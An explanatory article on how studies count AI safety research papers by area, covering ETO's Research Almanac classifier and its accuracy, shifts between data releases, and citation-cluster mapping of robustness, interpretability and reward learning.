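# Counting AI safety research by area: what publication data show and where they mislead

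## What does it mean to map safety research by counting papers?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Several groups have tried to measure the field by counting its publications. They collect papers, decide which ones concern safety, sort those into research areas, and report each area's size and growth rate. This is a form of bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, including their subjects, authors and citations. AI safety is hard to study this way. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

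Most people who want such counts have a decision to make. Donors want to know what an organisation has produced before they give it money, which is one of the two reasons Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020) gave for collecting papers in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a hand-sorted list of some 800 links meant partly to help new researchers see their options. Newcomers also build such tools themselves. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one, made by having a language model read the literature after its creator found no clear way to locate relevant papers. Governments get such counts through advisers such as ETO, which is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown institute that writes largely for policymakers.

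### Five decisions behind every count

Anyone who counts safety papers has to make five choices, and competent people make all five differently: which collection of papers to use, which of those papers qualify as safety research, which areas to sort them into, how to assign each paper to an area, and what total to divide by when reporting a share.

The choice of corpus affects the count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers only papers that ten large conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025, 69,290 of which had usable abstracts. This excludes workshop papers, as well as preprints and company reports that never reached one of those conferences. Arb Research went through alignment preprints and a year of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish informally. A subject whose researchers mostly write blog posts will look much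 smaller in the conference corpus than in Arb's.

Deciding which papers qualify is harder, because so much of machine learning relates to safety in some way. A broad definition includes general work on reliability, explanation and often bias, while a narrow one covers only misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro, who chose a narrow definition, call definitions their main design decision. Their rules for borderline cases exclude a paper on fooling an image classifier but include one on fooling a chatbot.

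According to *The Missing Layer* (2026), most existing schemes divide the field into areas along a single axis, usually by technical method (such as interpretability or formal verification) or by the kind of failure researchers want to prevent (such as misalignment). Eight areas recur often enough to need definitions.

| Area | What its papers study | Subject of one such paper |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeping systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | Whether a reasoning model resists attacks better when it computes for longer before answering |
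| Interpretability | How a model works inside | The internal steps a language model goes through on the way to an answer |
| Reward learning | Having a system infer its objective from people instead of being given it | Learning from a user's feedback what the user wants, then training an agent to pursue it |
| Alignment training | Training methods meant to make a model's behaviour match human intentions | Using people's ratings of answers to teach a language model to follow instructions |
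| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided | Whether a debate between AI systems helps people assess controversial claims |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its failures | Whether pop-up windows can trick an AI agent that operates a computer |
| Evaluations | Systematic tests of a system's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects | How long a task, measured in human working time, AI agents can complete |
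| Governance | The rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI | How to oversee AI systems that companies run internally |

The wording for robustness, interpretability, red-teaming and evaluations closely follows the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The examples are subjects of real papers, most of which come from that report's reference list or from Arb's review.

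These areas overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences as the reward signal, is both reward learning and alignment training, so a study that uses both labels needs a rule for classifying papers on it. A single label can also have two definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two for scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A paper on using fewer human labels for an easy task would fit the 2016 definition but probably not the 2022 one.

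The number of areas also affects how large each one looks. Riedel and Deibel used two areas, while Silva and Oduro used nineteen for safety alone. If a study split interpretability into three areas, each would look smaller than an undivided area with as many papers as all three combined. The level of detail often depends on who drew up the categories. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns that its level of detail on a topic mostly reflects the writer's familiarity with it, not its importance.

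### One area or several

Many papers belong to more than one area. A team that attacks a chatbot and then publishes the attacks as a test for other models has done both red-teaming and evaluation. A study can count each paper only in its main area or in every area it covers.

Suppose a corpus contains ten safety papers. Four are mainly about interpretability, and one of these also uses what it finds inside the model to help human supervisors. Three are mainly about red-teaming, and all three also publish their attacks as a test. Two are mainly about alignment training, one of them for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The last is only about scalable oversight. If each paper gets a label for every area it covers, the ten papers have fifteen labels in total.

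| Area | Main area only, share of 10 papers | Every area, share of 10 papers | Every area, share of 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Red-teaming | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Alignment training | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Scalable oversight | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Evaluations | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Sum | 100% | 150% | 100% |

Counting the same papers under every area they address, instead of only their main area, raises evaluations from zero to level with red-teaming and triples scalable oversight. The main-area method undercounts work that usually appears in papers mainly about something else. Counting every area gives a passing concern the same weight as a paper's whole purpose, and the shares no longer add up to 100%, which misleads readers who expect them to.

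Real studies mix the two. Silva and Oduro had a language model assign each paper a primary area and, optionally, a secondary one, and they calculated area shares from the primary areas. They allowed several labels for research methods, so these shares overlap. Of their safety papers, 93.8% use automated metrics, 37.6% analyse the inside of a model and 21.4% design attacks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a graded measure for a simpler split between safety and AI ethics. They divided the number of safety keywords in a paper by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics, and they label the 609 of their 6,442 papers that fall in between "mixed".

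The fifth decision is what to divide by, which is the only difference between the table's last two columns. On real data the gap can be much wider. The 761 interpretability papers in *Whose Safety?* make up 34.9% of the safety papers and about 1.1% of all papers in the corpus, and either figure could be reported as a "share of papers". Readers need the larger figure to see how safety researchers spend their effort, and the smaller one to see how much of machine learning goes into interpretability for safety.

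Comparing organisations raises the same problem with credit. Riedel and Deibel split each paper equally among the organisations associated with it and called the result "fractional papers". *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead splits credit by each institution's share of the authors, which favours institutions with more authors on a paper.

### Citations, keywords and readers

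Someone or something has to put each paper in its place, and there are three usual ways of doing it.

Sorting papers by citations does not require a list of areas beforehand. Software groups papers into citation clusters, whose members have stronger citation links to each other than to the rest of the literature, and a person then inspects and names each cluster. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses clusters of this kind. The clusters reflect what researchers read and cite, so they may not match the divisions a funder has in mind. A very new area may not yet have enough citations to form a cluster.

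Keyword searches take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but they match words without regard to meaning. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to image registration, which means lining up two pictures of the same thing. "Bias" can refer to a statistical property or a social harm.

A reader, whether a person or a model, can tell such cases apart. Arb's review used people, who describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the research they covered and spent about two hours on each entry. More often now the reader is a classifier, a model that assigns a paper to a class based on its title and abstract. ETO had staff label articles according to a written definition, revised the definition over several rounds, and then built a classifier to label a far larger corpus the same way. Silva and Oduro instead gave their definitions directly to a language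 model. People and models both apply a definition that somebody wrote, so this method depends more openly than the others on the second of the five decisions. The methods also combine well. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to narrow the field and a language model to remove the false matches.

### The first counts

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) of the University of Zagreb made one of the earliest attempts to count papers across the whole field. They wrote search queries for about a dozen topics, including explainability, adversarial robustness, fairness, value alignment, reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in its objective) and AI policy. They tuned the queries on Scopus, a large index of academic literature, until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, then ran them on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for the years 1985 to 2019. They don't report the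 total number of papers, but it must have been in the thousands, since "machine learning" occurs 3,052 times among the articles' keywords.

They found a marked rise in activity from 2015, with interpretability and explainable AI as the largest source of growth. That result is somewhat suspect because their explainability query required only the word "explainable" together with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "AI", and the journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. A good part of what they counted was probably ordinary applied machine learning that included an explanation. The 90% figure doesn't rule this out, because it depends on what they accepted as on topic. It also doesn't show how many relevant papers a query missed. Their value alignment search, for instance, required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on the subject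 could easily omit.

Juric and colleagues' best-known complaint is that there is a "severe lack" of research into concrete policies for AI. The count behind it shows almost no AI policy papers until 2018 and strong growth afterwards, but the query matched only the phrases "AI policy" and "AI governance", so it could miss a law review article on regulating algorithms. The complaint itself is mainly a judgement about content, since they write in the same paper that many papers on AI governance exist but concrete proposals are missing. They acknowledge that they did not read all the papers they covered, and their listed limitations include distortion from the search queries and the tendency of some safety work to stay out of peer-reviewed outlets.

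Riedel and Deibel took the opposite approach in the database they announced in December 2020, sorting a small number of papers by hand. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with an explicit safety focus, which came to about 360 items. They added some 570 others less systematically, including older work, blog posts and papers from elsewhere. They divided everything into technical safety (the design and understanding of systems) and "meta" safety (forecasting, governance and strategy). They included only papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without that motivation, which kept the large general literature on adversarial examples from dominating the database.

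It is hard to judge from a paper's text what motivated it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that the database included one robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks but left out another from the same year with four times the citations. He said the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind, and suggested that judging motive can turn into judging affiliation. Riedel accepted that the criterion could favour known organisations, and proposed to fix the inconsistency by dropping most of the borderline papers, including DeepMind's. Steinhardt preferred to keep the early papers that had opened up productive lines of work. Riedel was open to that but said that neither compiler had the expertise to recognise them.

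In the same database, technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Papers from all organisations fell less, from 92 to 82, and when blog posts were included, the count was higher in 2020 than in 2019. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, late reporting by the organisations and a real shift towards informal publishing as explanations, but found none convincing. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

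## How much of all AI research is about safety?

About 2% to 3% of English-language research articles on AI are about safety, broadly defined. This estimate comes from ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends. *Introducing Research Almanac* announced the dashboard's launch in May 2023, along with a new classifier for safety articles. The Almanac uses ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including the open databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

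### From a definition to a count

ETO began with a written definition of safety research, which in substance covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with as few harmful side effects as possible. ETO normally includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, testing of deployed systems, and research into AI that coordinates well with people. It leaves out most work on privacy, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and studies of safety research itself. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, and an article on making AI more accurate in general probably does not. Safety must be an article's main subject, and unclear cases count as "no".

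ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two groups agreed on 75% of those, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus.

To get more training material than people could mark by hand, ETO used weak supervision, in which simple rules produce many imperfect labels. It added 15,000 unmarked AI articles to the marked ones, then used 15% of the combined set to develop the rules, 15% to check the result and 70% to train the model. One rule might label an article "safety" whenever its abstract contains a certain phrase, and another might assign a label based on the year of publication. ETO tested the rules on the development articles and kept only those whose precision, the share of their labels that were correct, was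 at least 74%.

The documentation lists 83 rules, of which 69 match keywords, text patterns or dates and 14 depend on which group of similarly worded articles a paper belongs to. On average, about five rules applied to each development article, and they gave conflicting results for roughly a tenth of them.

Software combined the votes into one weak label per article. ETO used those labels to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that uses features of the text to estimate the probability that an article is about safety. ETO then ran the trained model on every article in the corpus that had an English title or abstract and that a separate model had already tagged as AI research. The count therefore excludes any safety paper that the separate model did not tag as AI.

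### How accurate the classifier is

ETO reports that, measured against staff labels, its final model had a precision of 73.1% (the share of flagged articles that belong to the class) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of articles in the class that the model flagged).

If the checking set held 1,000 safety articles, a model with these scores would find 798 and miss 202. It would also flag 294 articles that are not about safety, bringing the number flagged to 1,092. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the total is only 9% too high even though more than a quarter of the flagged articles were flagged wrongly.

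The same 9% correction can't be applied to the worldwide count because the checking set was too unlike the corpus. ETO also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number: 76.3% for safety articles, and 82.5% as the average of safety and non-safety articles. These scores imply that about 31% of the checking articles were about safety and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. At that rate, it would produce over 200,000 false positives among the roughly 1.8 million AI articles in the latest release, several times the number of articles it actually flags. It must therefore wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary AI papers. This makes sense because ETO took some of the articles its staff marked from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, where many papers are close to safety research but don't qualify.

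How much less often is unknown, but wrongly flagging even 1% of ordinary AI articles would add about 18,000 papers to the count, or nearly a third of the latest total. ETO tells readers to treat all these numbers as estimates.

### Three releases

ETO has published safety figures for three overlapping six-year periods. It reported the first in *The state of global AI safety research* in April 2024 and the second a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It released the third when it refreshed the dashboard in 2026, as described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

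| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000* |
| Share of all AI articles | 2% | 2% | 3%* |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | see country table |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 | see country table |
| Share with a US affiliation | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Share with a Chinese affiliation | 12% | 12% | 12% |
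| Share with a European affiliation | 19% | 18% | – |
| US share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most-cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The asterisks mark figures calculated from country tables. For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with a US affiliation and reports that these are 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation on ETO's tables for AI as a whole gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety makes up about 3% of AI research.

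The increase from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022 in *The state of global AI research*, and 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that total. Both counts are rounded, so the reported 2% could still be right, but the true share was probably just under 2.5%.

A share pooled over six years also hides a trend. Between 2017 and 2022, yearly output of safety articles grew 315% while that of AI research as a whole grew 121%, so safety's share nearly doubled. The share rose much more steeply at the big conferences, where Silva and Oduro found that safety went from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

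The share is small even under this generous definition because the denominator includes everything people do with AI. Medicine alone accounts for nearly 200,000 of the 2019–2024 articles. Research on large language models passed 130,000 articles in the same period, more than twice the safety total.

The 2% figure reached the press through Semafor, which also reported that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure would help anyone who wants more money for safety research, but ETO's main design choice, a broad definition of the field, raised it. Semafor's reporter thought the 30,000 papers in the same data sounded like a lot for such a young technology.

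### Countries and organisations

According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, an article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. A paper by one author in Texas and another in Tokyo therefore counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The table covers 2019–2024, and its fourth column shows each country's safety articles as a share of all its AI articles.

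| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Safety as share of its AI articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 3.9% | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 3.2% | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 1.2% | 13.0 | 11.4 |
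| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3.4% | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | – | 50.9 | – |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2.9% | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2.5% | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 1.6% | 26.9 | 13.9 |

China publishes far more AI research than the United States, but the share about safety is only a third as large, at least in English. The gap was wider for 2017–2021, when Semafor put safety's share at 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. The totals also understate how quickly China is catching up. If output in each country grew steadily, American researchers published about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 and about 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese researchers went from fewer than 500 to about 2,000. The Chinese numbers are, if anything, too low, because the corpus holds few Chinese-language publications and ETO leaves them out of the Almanac.

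The pattern is much the same for highly cited work. Among safety articles in the top tenth by citations for their year, 1,643 have a US affiliation and 916 a Chinese one. The American lead comes almost entirely from volume rather than quality, since about 14% of each country's safety articles reach the top tenth.

In all nine countries where the comparison is possible, safety articles are cited more on average than AI articles generally. But a few famous papers can raise these averages a lot. Google's 363 safety articles average 199.5 citations each, and its 119 most-cited ones account for nearly nine tenths of the company's total.

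Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452) and Stanford (445). Tsinghua published the most highly cited safety articles (145), ahead of Carnegie Mellon (126). Google ranks seventh overall and Microsoft tenth, and the next companies are IBM, Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba, Meta, Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the top ten companies, so each published fewer articles than Baidu, which had 76.

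Small differences in these rankings should carry little weight. ETO does not merge subsidiaries with their parents, so it can count papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" under different organisations. The order also changed sharply between releases. In the 2018–2023 data, Google ranked first, and Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only non-American organisation in the top ten.

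### The missing American articles

It is puzzling that the number of articles with a US affiliation rises and then falls. It is 12,000 for 2017–2022 (40% of 30,000), 13,500 for 2018–2023 (30% of 45,000), and 11,829 for 2019–2024.

Moving a six-year window forward by a year removes the oldest year and adds a newer one, so the American count could fall by about 1,700 in the last step only if American researchers published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO's own table shows American output growing 66% between 2019 and 2024. Rounding can't explain the drop either, because even if "about 45,000" meant 42,500, 30% of it would be 12,750, which is still above the later count.

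A change in the data can account for it. In October 2025 ETO replaced the system that links authors to organisations and countries. The old system relied mostly on links supplied by ETO's sources, while the new one uses ETO's own model to work out the links from the affiliations as written. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warned that "some publication counts have gone down" because of corrections. The 2019–2024 release uses the new links.

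In the same update, ETO dropped the commercial index Web of Science as a source and lost about 7% of its publications. This had a smaller effect on the American count. A 7% cut would lower 13,500 to about 12,600, which is still above 11,829 even before adding a year of growth. The cut would barely change the American share, because ETO found that the losses were fairly even across regions.

So the new affiliation system is the most likely cause of the fall in the American share of safety articles from 30% to 21%. ETO has not published American safety figures for the same years under both systems, so this can't be checked directly. The American share of all AI articles also fell, from 18% in the 2017–2022 data to 14% in the 2019–2024 data, which gives the explanation some support. But that is a drop of about a fifth, while the American share of safety articles fell by nearly a third, so something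 else probably contributed too.

Part of the fall in the American share came before October 2025. The share dropped from 40% to 30% between the first two releases, and ETO has documented no cause. The corpus's log of major changes has only one entry between November 2023 and October 2025, for the addition of new subjects. ETO remarked at the time that American authors had slipped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans among highly cited articles, and that this might mean nothing. But in ETO's own figures for those articles, the American share fell much further, from 58% to 44%, while the European share rose from 15% to 17%.

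Thousands of the safety articles added between those two releases probably had no country attached. The safety total rose by about 15,000 articles, while American articles rose by about 1,500, Chinese by 1,800 and European by 2,400. That leaves more than 9,000 with no recorded author in any of the three. Researchers elsewhere can hardly have written them all, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan, the only other places in the top ten, together have 5,930 safety articles for the whole of 2019–2024. ETO includes articles with no country in its worldwide totals but may leave them out of its country figures.

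*Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, but that alone would not explain the new total. If output grew steadily over 2017–2022, it reached 8,000 or 9,000 articles in 2022. For the total to rise from 30,000 to 45,000 when 2023 replaced 2017, there would have to be about 17,000 articles in 2023, double the year before. ETO cautions that the latest two years in the corpus may be materially incomplete, so some of the increase probably came from older articles that were added later.

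Affiliations are disappearing from at least one of the corpus's sources. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* confirmed the decline by examining more than 13 million records of journal articles published between 2018 and 2025. Whether this affected ETO's safety figures is unknown. The gaps in the latest release are large in any case: at least 43% of its safety articles have no recorded author in any of the top ten countries, compared with at least 30% of AI articles in general. Some of those authors work in smaller countries, but ETO acknowledges in its *Documentation* for a sister tool, the Country Activity Tracker, that even under the new system some publications have no country or the wrong one.

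For these reasons, 21% is better read as close to a minimum for the American share than as a best estimate. The fall from 40% is not evidence that American researchers are abandoning safety. Comparisons within one release are more reliable, because each release uses one method throughout. They indicate that American output is growing, but more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten.

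### One total, no areas

ETO's classifier gives each article a single yes-or-no label for safety, so a paper on explaining credit scores and a paper on whether a language model would deceive its developers each add one to the total. Safety research could grow 315% because of a boom in explainability while alignment work stayed flat, and the published figures would not show it. A funder also cannot use them to find out whether oversight gets more attention than robustness.

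The Almanac's 2026 refresh added a page on adversarial machine learning, which overlaps with robustness, but ETO presents it as a topic within AI, not as part of the safety total. ETO publishes the safety label for each AI article in OpenAlex that has an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes the dataset. Anyone can download the flagged articles and sort them into areas, though the resulting counts would include the classifier's false positives.

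## What groups appear when papers are sorted by citations or wording?

Researchers can identify the field's areas by having software group papers that cite each other or use similar language, then looking at what each group contains. In 2022, Toner and Acharya grouped papers by citations, and their largest group was about tricking machine learning models with doctored inputs. A team led by Jan Kirchner grouped papers by wording the same year, and its largest group was about the theoretical foundations of alignment. Much of the difference comes from what each team fed into the software.

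### How citation clustering works

Software that looks for groups of papers that mostly cite each other needs a score for how good a division is. A common score is modularity, which is the share of citation links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if each paper kept the same number of links but the links were placed at random.

Suppose papers A, B and C are all linked to each other, as are D, E and F, and C is also linked to D. If the groups are ABC and DEF, six of the seven links (86%) fall inside a group, compared with 50% expected by chance. Modularity is the difference between these shares, 0.36. If C moves to the second group, five of the seven links (71%) fall inside a group, compared with 59% expected by chance, so modularity drops to 0.12. Putting all six papers in one group gives a modularity of zero, because every link would also fall inside it by chance.

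Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, grouped about 55 million papers by their 1.4 billion citation links, without listing topics in advance. They used the Leiden algorithm, which searches for divisions with high modularity and has a setting for how finely to divide. They tried 20 starting values and kept the one that brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred papers, so the rough size of a topic was their choice. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, which left 126,915 clusters, and added the leftover and newer papers to whichever cluster they had the most links with.

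More than half of the documents in Rahkovsky and colleagues' databases had no recorded citations or references, so they were left off the map. The boundaries between clusters are also loose. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked them against review articles, which usually cover one coherent topic, and found that on average only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. An area as broad as interpretability is therefore probably spread over several clusters, and measuring its size means finding them and adding them up.

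### From 25 keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya searched CSET's map for three areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They took the areas from a 2018 post by DeepMind researchers, a list of research topics for an Open Philanthropy fellowship and a 2018 literature review, and drew up 25 keywords. Ten were for robustness, including "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". Three were for interpretability: "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". Nine were for reward learning, including "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". The other three were general terms such as "AI alignment".

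The keywords served only to find promising clusters, which Toner and Acharya then narrowed down in three steps.

1. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers according to a CSET classifier. There were 42.
2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent recent papers in each cluster. This removed 29 clusters, on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records, and left 13.
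3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster to estimate how many of its papers were relevant, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. Eight clusters reached their minimum of 40%.

The 5% threshold is set low so that a cluster can qualify even if nearly all its papers use other vocabulary. This method therefore finds work that a keyword search would miss.

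The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. The table's last column multiplies each cluster's size by its estimated relevance. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photo of a school bus altered so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but a classifier labels it "ostrich". Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what goal might be behind observed behaviour.

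| Area | Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevance | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
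| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 1,095 |
| Reward learning | People training robots by teaching and giving feedback | 435 | 62% | 270 |

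All five clusters that failed the last step were candidates for interpretability. Four covered data visualisation (28% relevant), robot movements that people can anticipate (16%), language processing (16%) and "disentanglement", which means training models whose internal variables match real-world concepts (12%). The fifth included papers on negotiation, English classes and after-action reviews (15%), and Toner and Acharya could not identify a theme. Interpretability probably had so many false candidates because many fields use its keywords. By Toner and Acharya's estimates, the cutoff also excluded about 530 relevant papers in these five clusters, an eighth as many as in the two that stayed in.

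The United States led in robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, and both American and Chinese output in them grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was far behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged European work because people expected it to create a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they don't test this. In reward learning, the EU was second with little recent growth, and China had risen to third. Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters, so the low Chinese figure for interpretability probably isn't due to the English search terms.

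### How many of the papers are about safety?

The 15,197 papers include many that Toner and Acharya would not call safety research. Counting only the estimated number of relevant papers in each cluster changes the relative sizes of the areas.

| Area | All papers | Relevant papers | Relevant papers, appendix figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 (40%) | 5,640 (44%) | 5,640 (46%) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 (33%) | 4,200 (33%) | 4,200 (34%) |
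| Reward learning | 4,039 (27%) | 2,896 (23%) | 2,545 (21%) |
| Total | 15,197 | 12,736 | 12,385 |

Robustness is about one and a half times the size of reward learning on raw totals, and nearly twice as large after weighting. The order of the three areas is fairly reliable, because it would stay the same even if every estimate were off by the full ten points in the direction most likely to change it.

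The last column is included because the report gives two sets of figures for reward learning. In its main table, the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning is 81% relevant and the one on training robots is 62%. In the appendix, they are 56% and 59%. The 25-point gap for inverse reinforcement learning is too large for the stated margin of error to explain. A change of mind about whether learning from demonstrations counts doesn't seem to explain it either, since the cluster with the most of that work is at 68% in both places. One table may be out of date. Acharya's summary, written three months later, mentions only two reward-learning clusters, which adds to the confusion.

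Whether to count learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a person do something and tries to copy it, matters much more than this discrepancy. Toner and Acharya included it but called the decision borderline, because much of the work didn't seem to be aimed at giving systems richer goals. Learning from demonstrations makes up most of the largest reward-learning cluster. If all of it was counted as relevant, excluding it would have cut the cluster's relevant share from 68% to below 18%, well short of the cutoff. The cluster's 2,252 papers would then have left the count, and reward learning would have had at most 1,787.

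Toner and Acharya also concluded that reward learning as a whole fits less comfortably under "AI safety" than robustness and interpretability do. All three reward learning clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact, and much of the work seemed to be about making robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya did know of researchers who studied reward learning because they worried about misspecified goals. The area's most-cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, while those Toner and Acharya highlight for robustness and interpretability are from 2014 and 2015.

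They also compared the eight clusters with the nearly 2,000 clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI. Those clusters contained over 1.9 million papers, and the eight held about 0.8% of them. From this they inferred that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. Counting only the relevant papers gives about 0.7%. Both figures are better read as a rough minimum, because they leave out safety papers in other clusters and all areas beyond the three. ETO's classifier, which identifies safety papers regardless of cluster and covers more subjects, later gave an estimate of 2%.

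### What the keywords decided in advance

The clusters came from citations, but Toner and Acharya used keywords to choose which ones to examine. The effect is clearest for robustness, which covers both attacks and unfamiliar conditions, usually called "distributional shift". Toner and Acharya left that phrase out because researchers use it across so much of machine learning, but kept "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning". They then found that adversarial examples dominated robustness. That may well have been true, but their search was much better at finding work on attacks than on shifts. When the Emerging Technology Observatory searched a later version of the map in 2024 using its safety classifier's labels, the notable clusters included one on detecting inputs unlike the training data. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn attention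 away from related problems, but their data can't show whether it had.

Searching with different keywords produces a different field. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched CSET's data for "trustworthy AI" using terms from a risk management framework by the American standards agency NIST. They found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of articles matched. According to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, these clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, about twice as many as Toner and Acharya's eight clusters contained from all years. Explainability and robustness were prominent again, but so was privacy, and there was considerable work on fairness. Neither privacy nor fairness had been among Toner and Acharya's keywords.

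The rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI from the totals. Toner and Acharya came across it while exploring the map. Its second most-cited work was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out practical research problems and was one of the best-known papers on AI safety at the time. They estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant, just enough to pass their last test, but it contained so much philosophy and futurism that fewer than half its papers were classified as AI research. They described the cluster in an appendix instead.

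Small areas had little chance of appearing. "Scalable supervision", "wireheading" (a system tampering with its own reward) and "specification gaming" (satisfying an objective as written but not as intended) were all on the keyword list, but none of the eight clusters is about them. A cluster of 1,000 papers qualified only if at least 50 contained a keyword, so 20 papers on scalable supervision in a cluster that size would not have been enough, however important.

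### Sorting by wording

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), which also appeared as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), to help newcomers find their way around the field. They collected blogs, books, interview transcripts and other material, but based their groups on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, the two largest sources. For the arXiv papers, they started with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography and added papers from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches.

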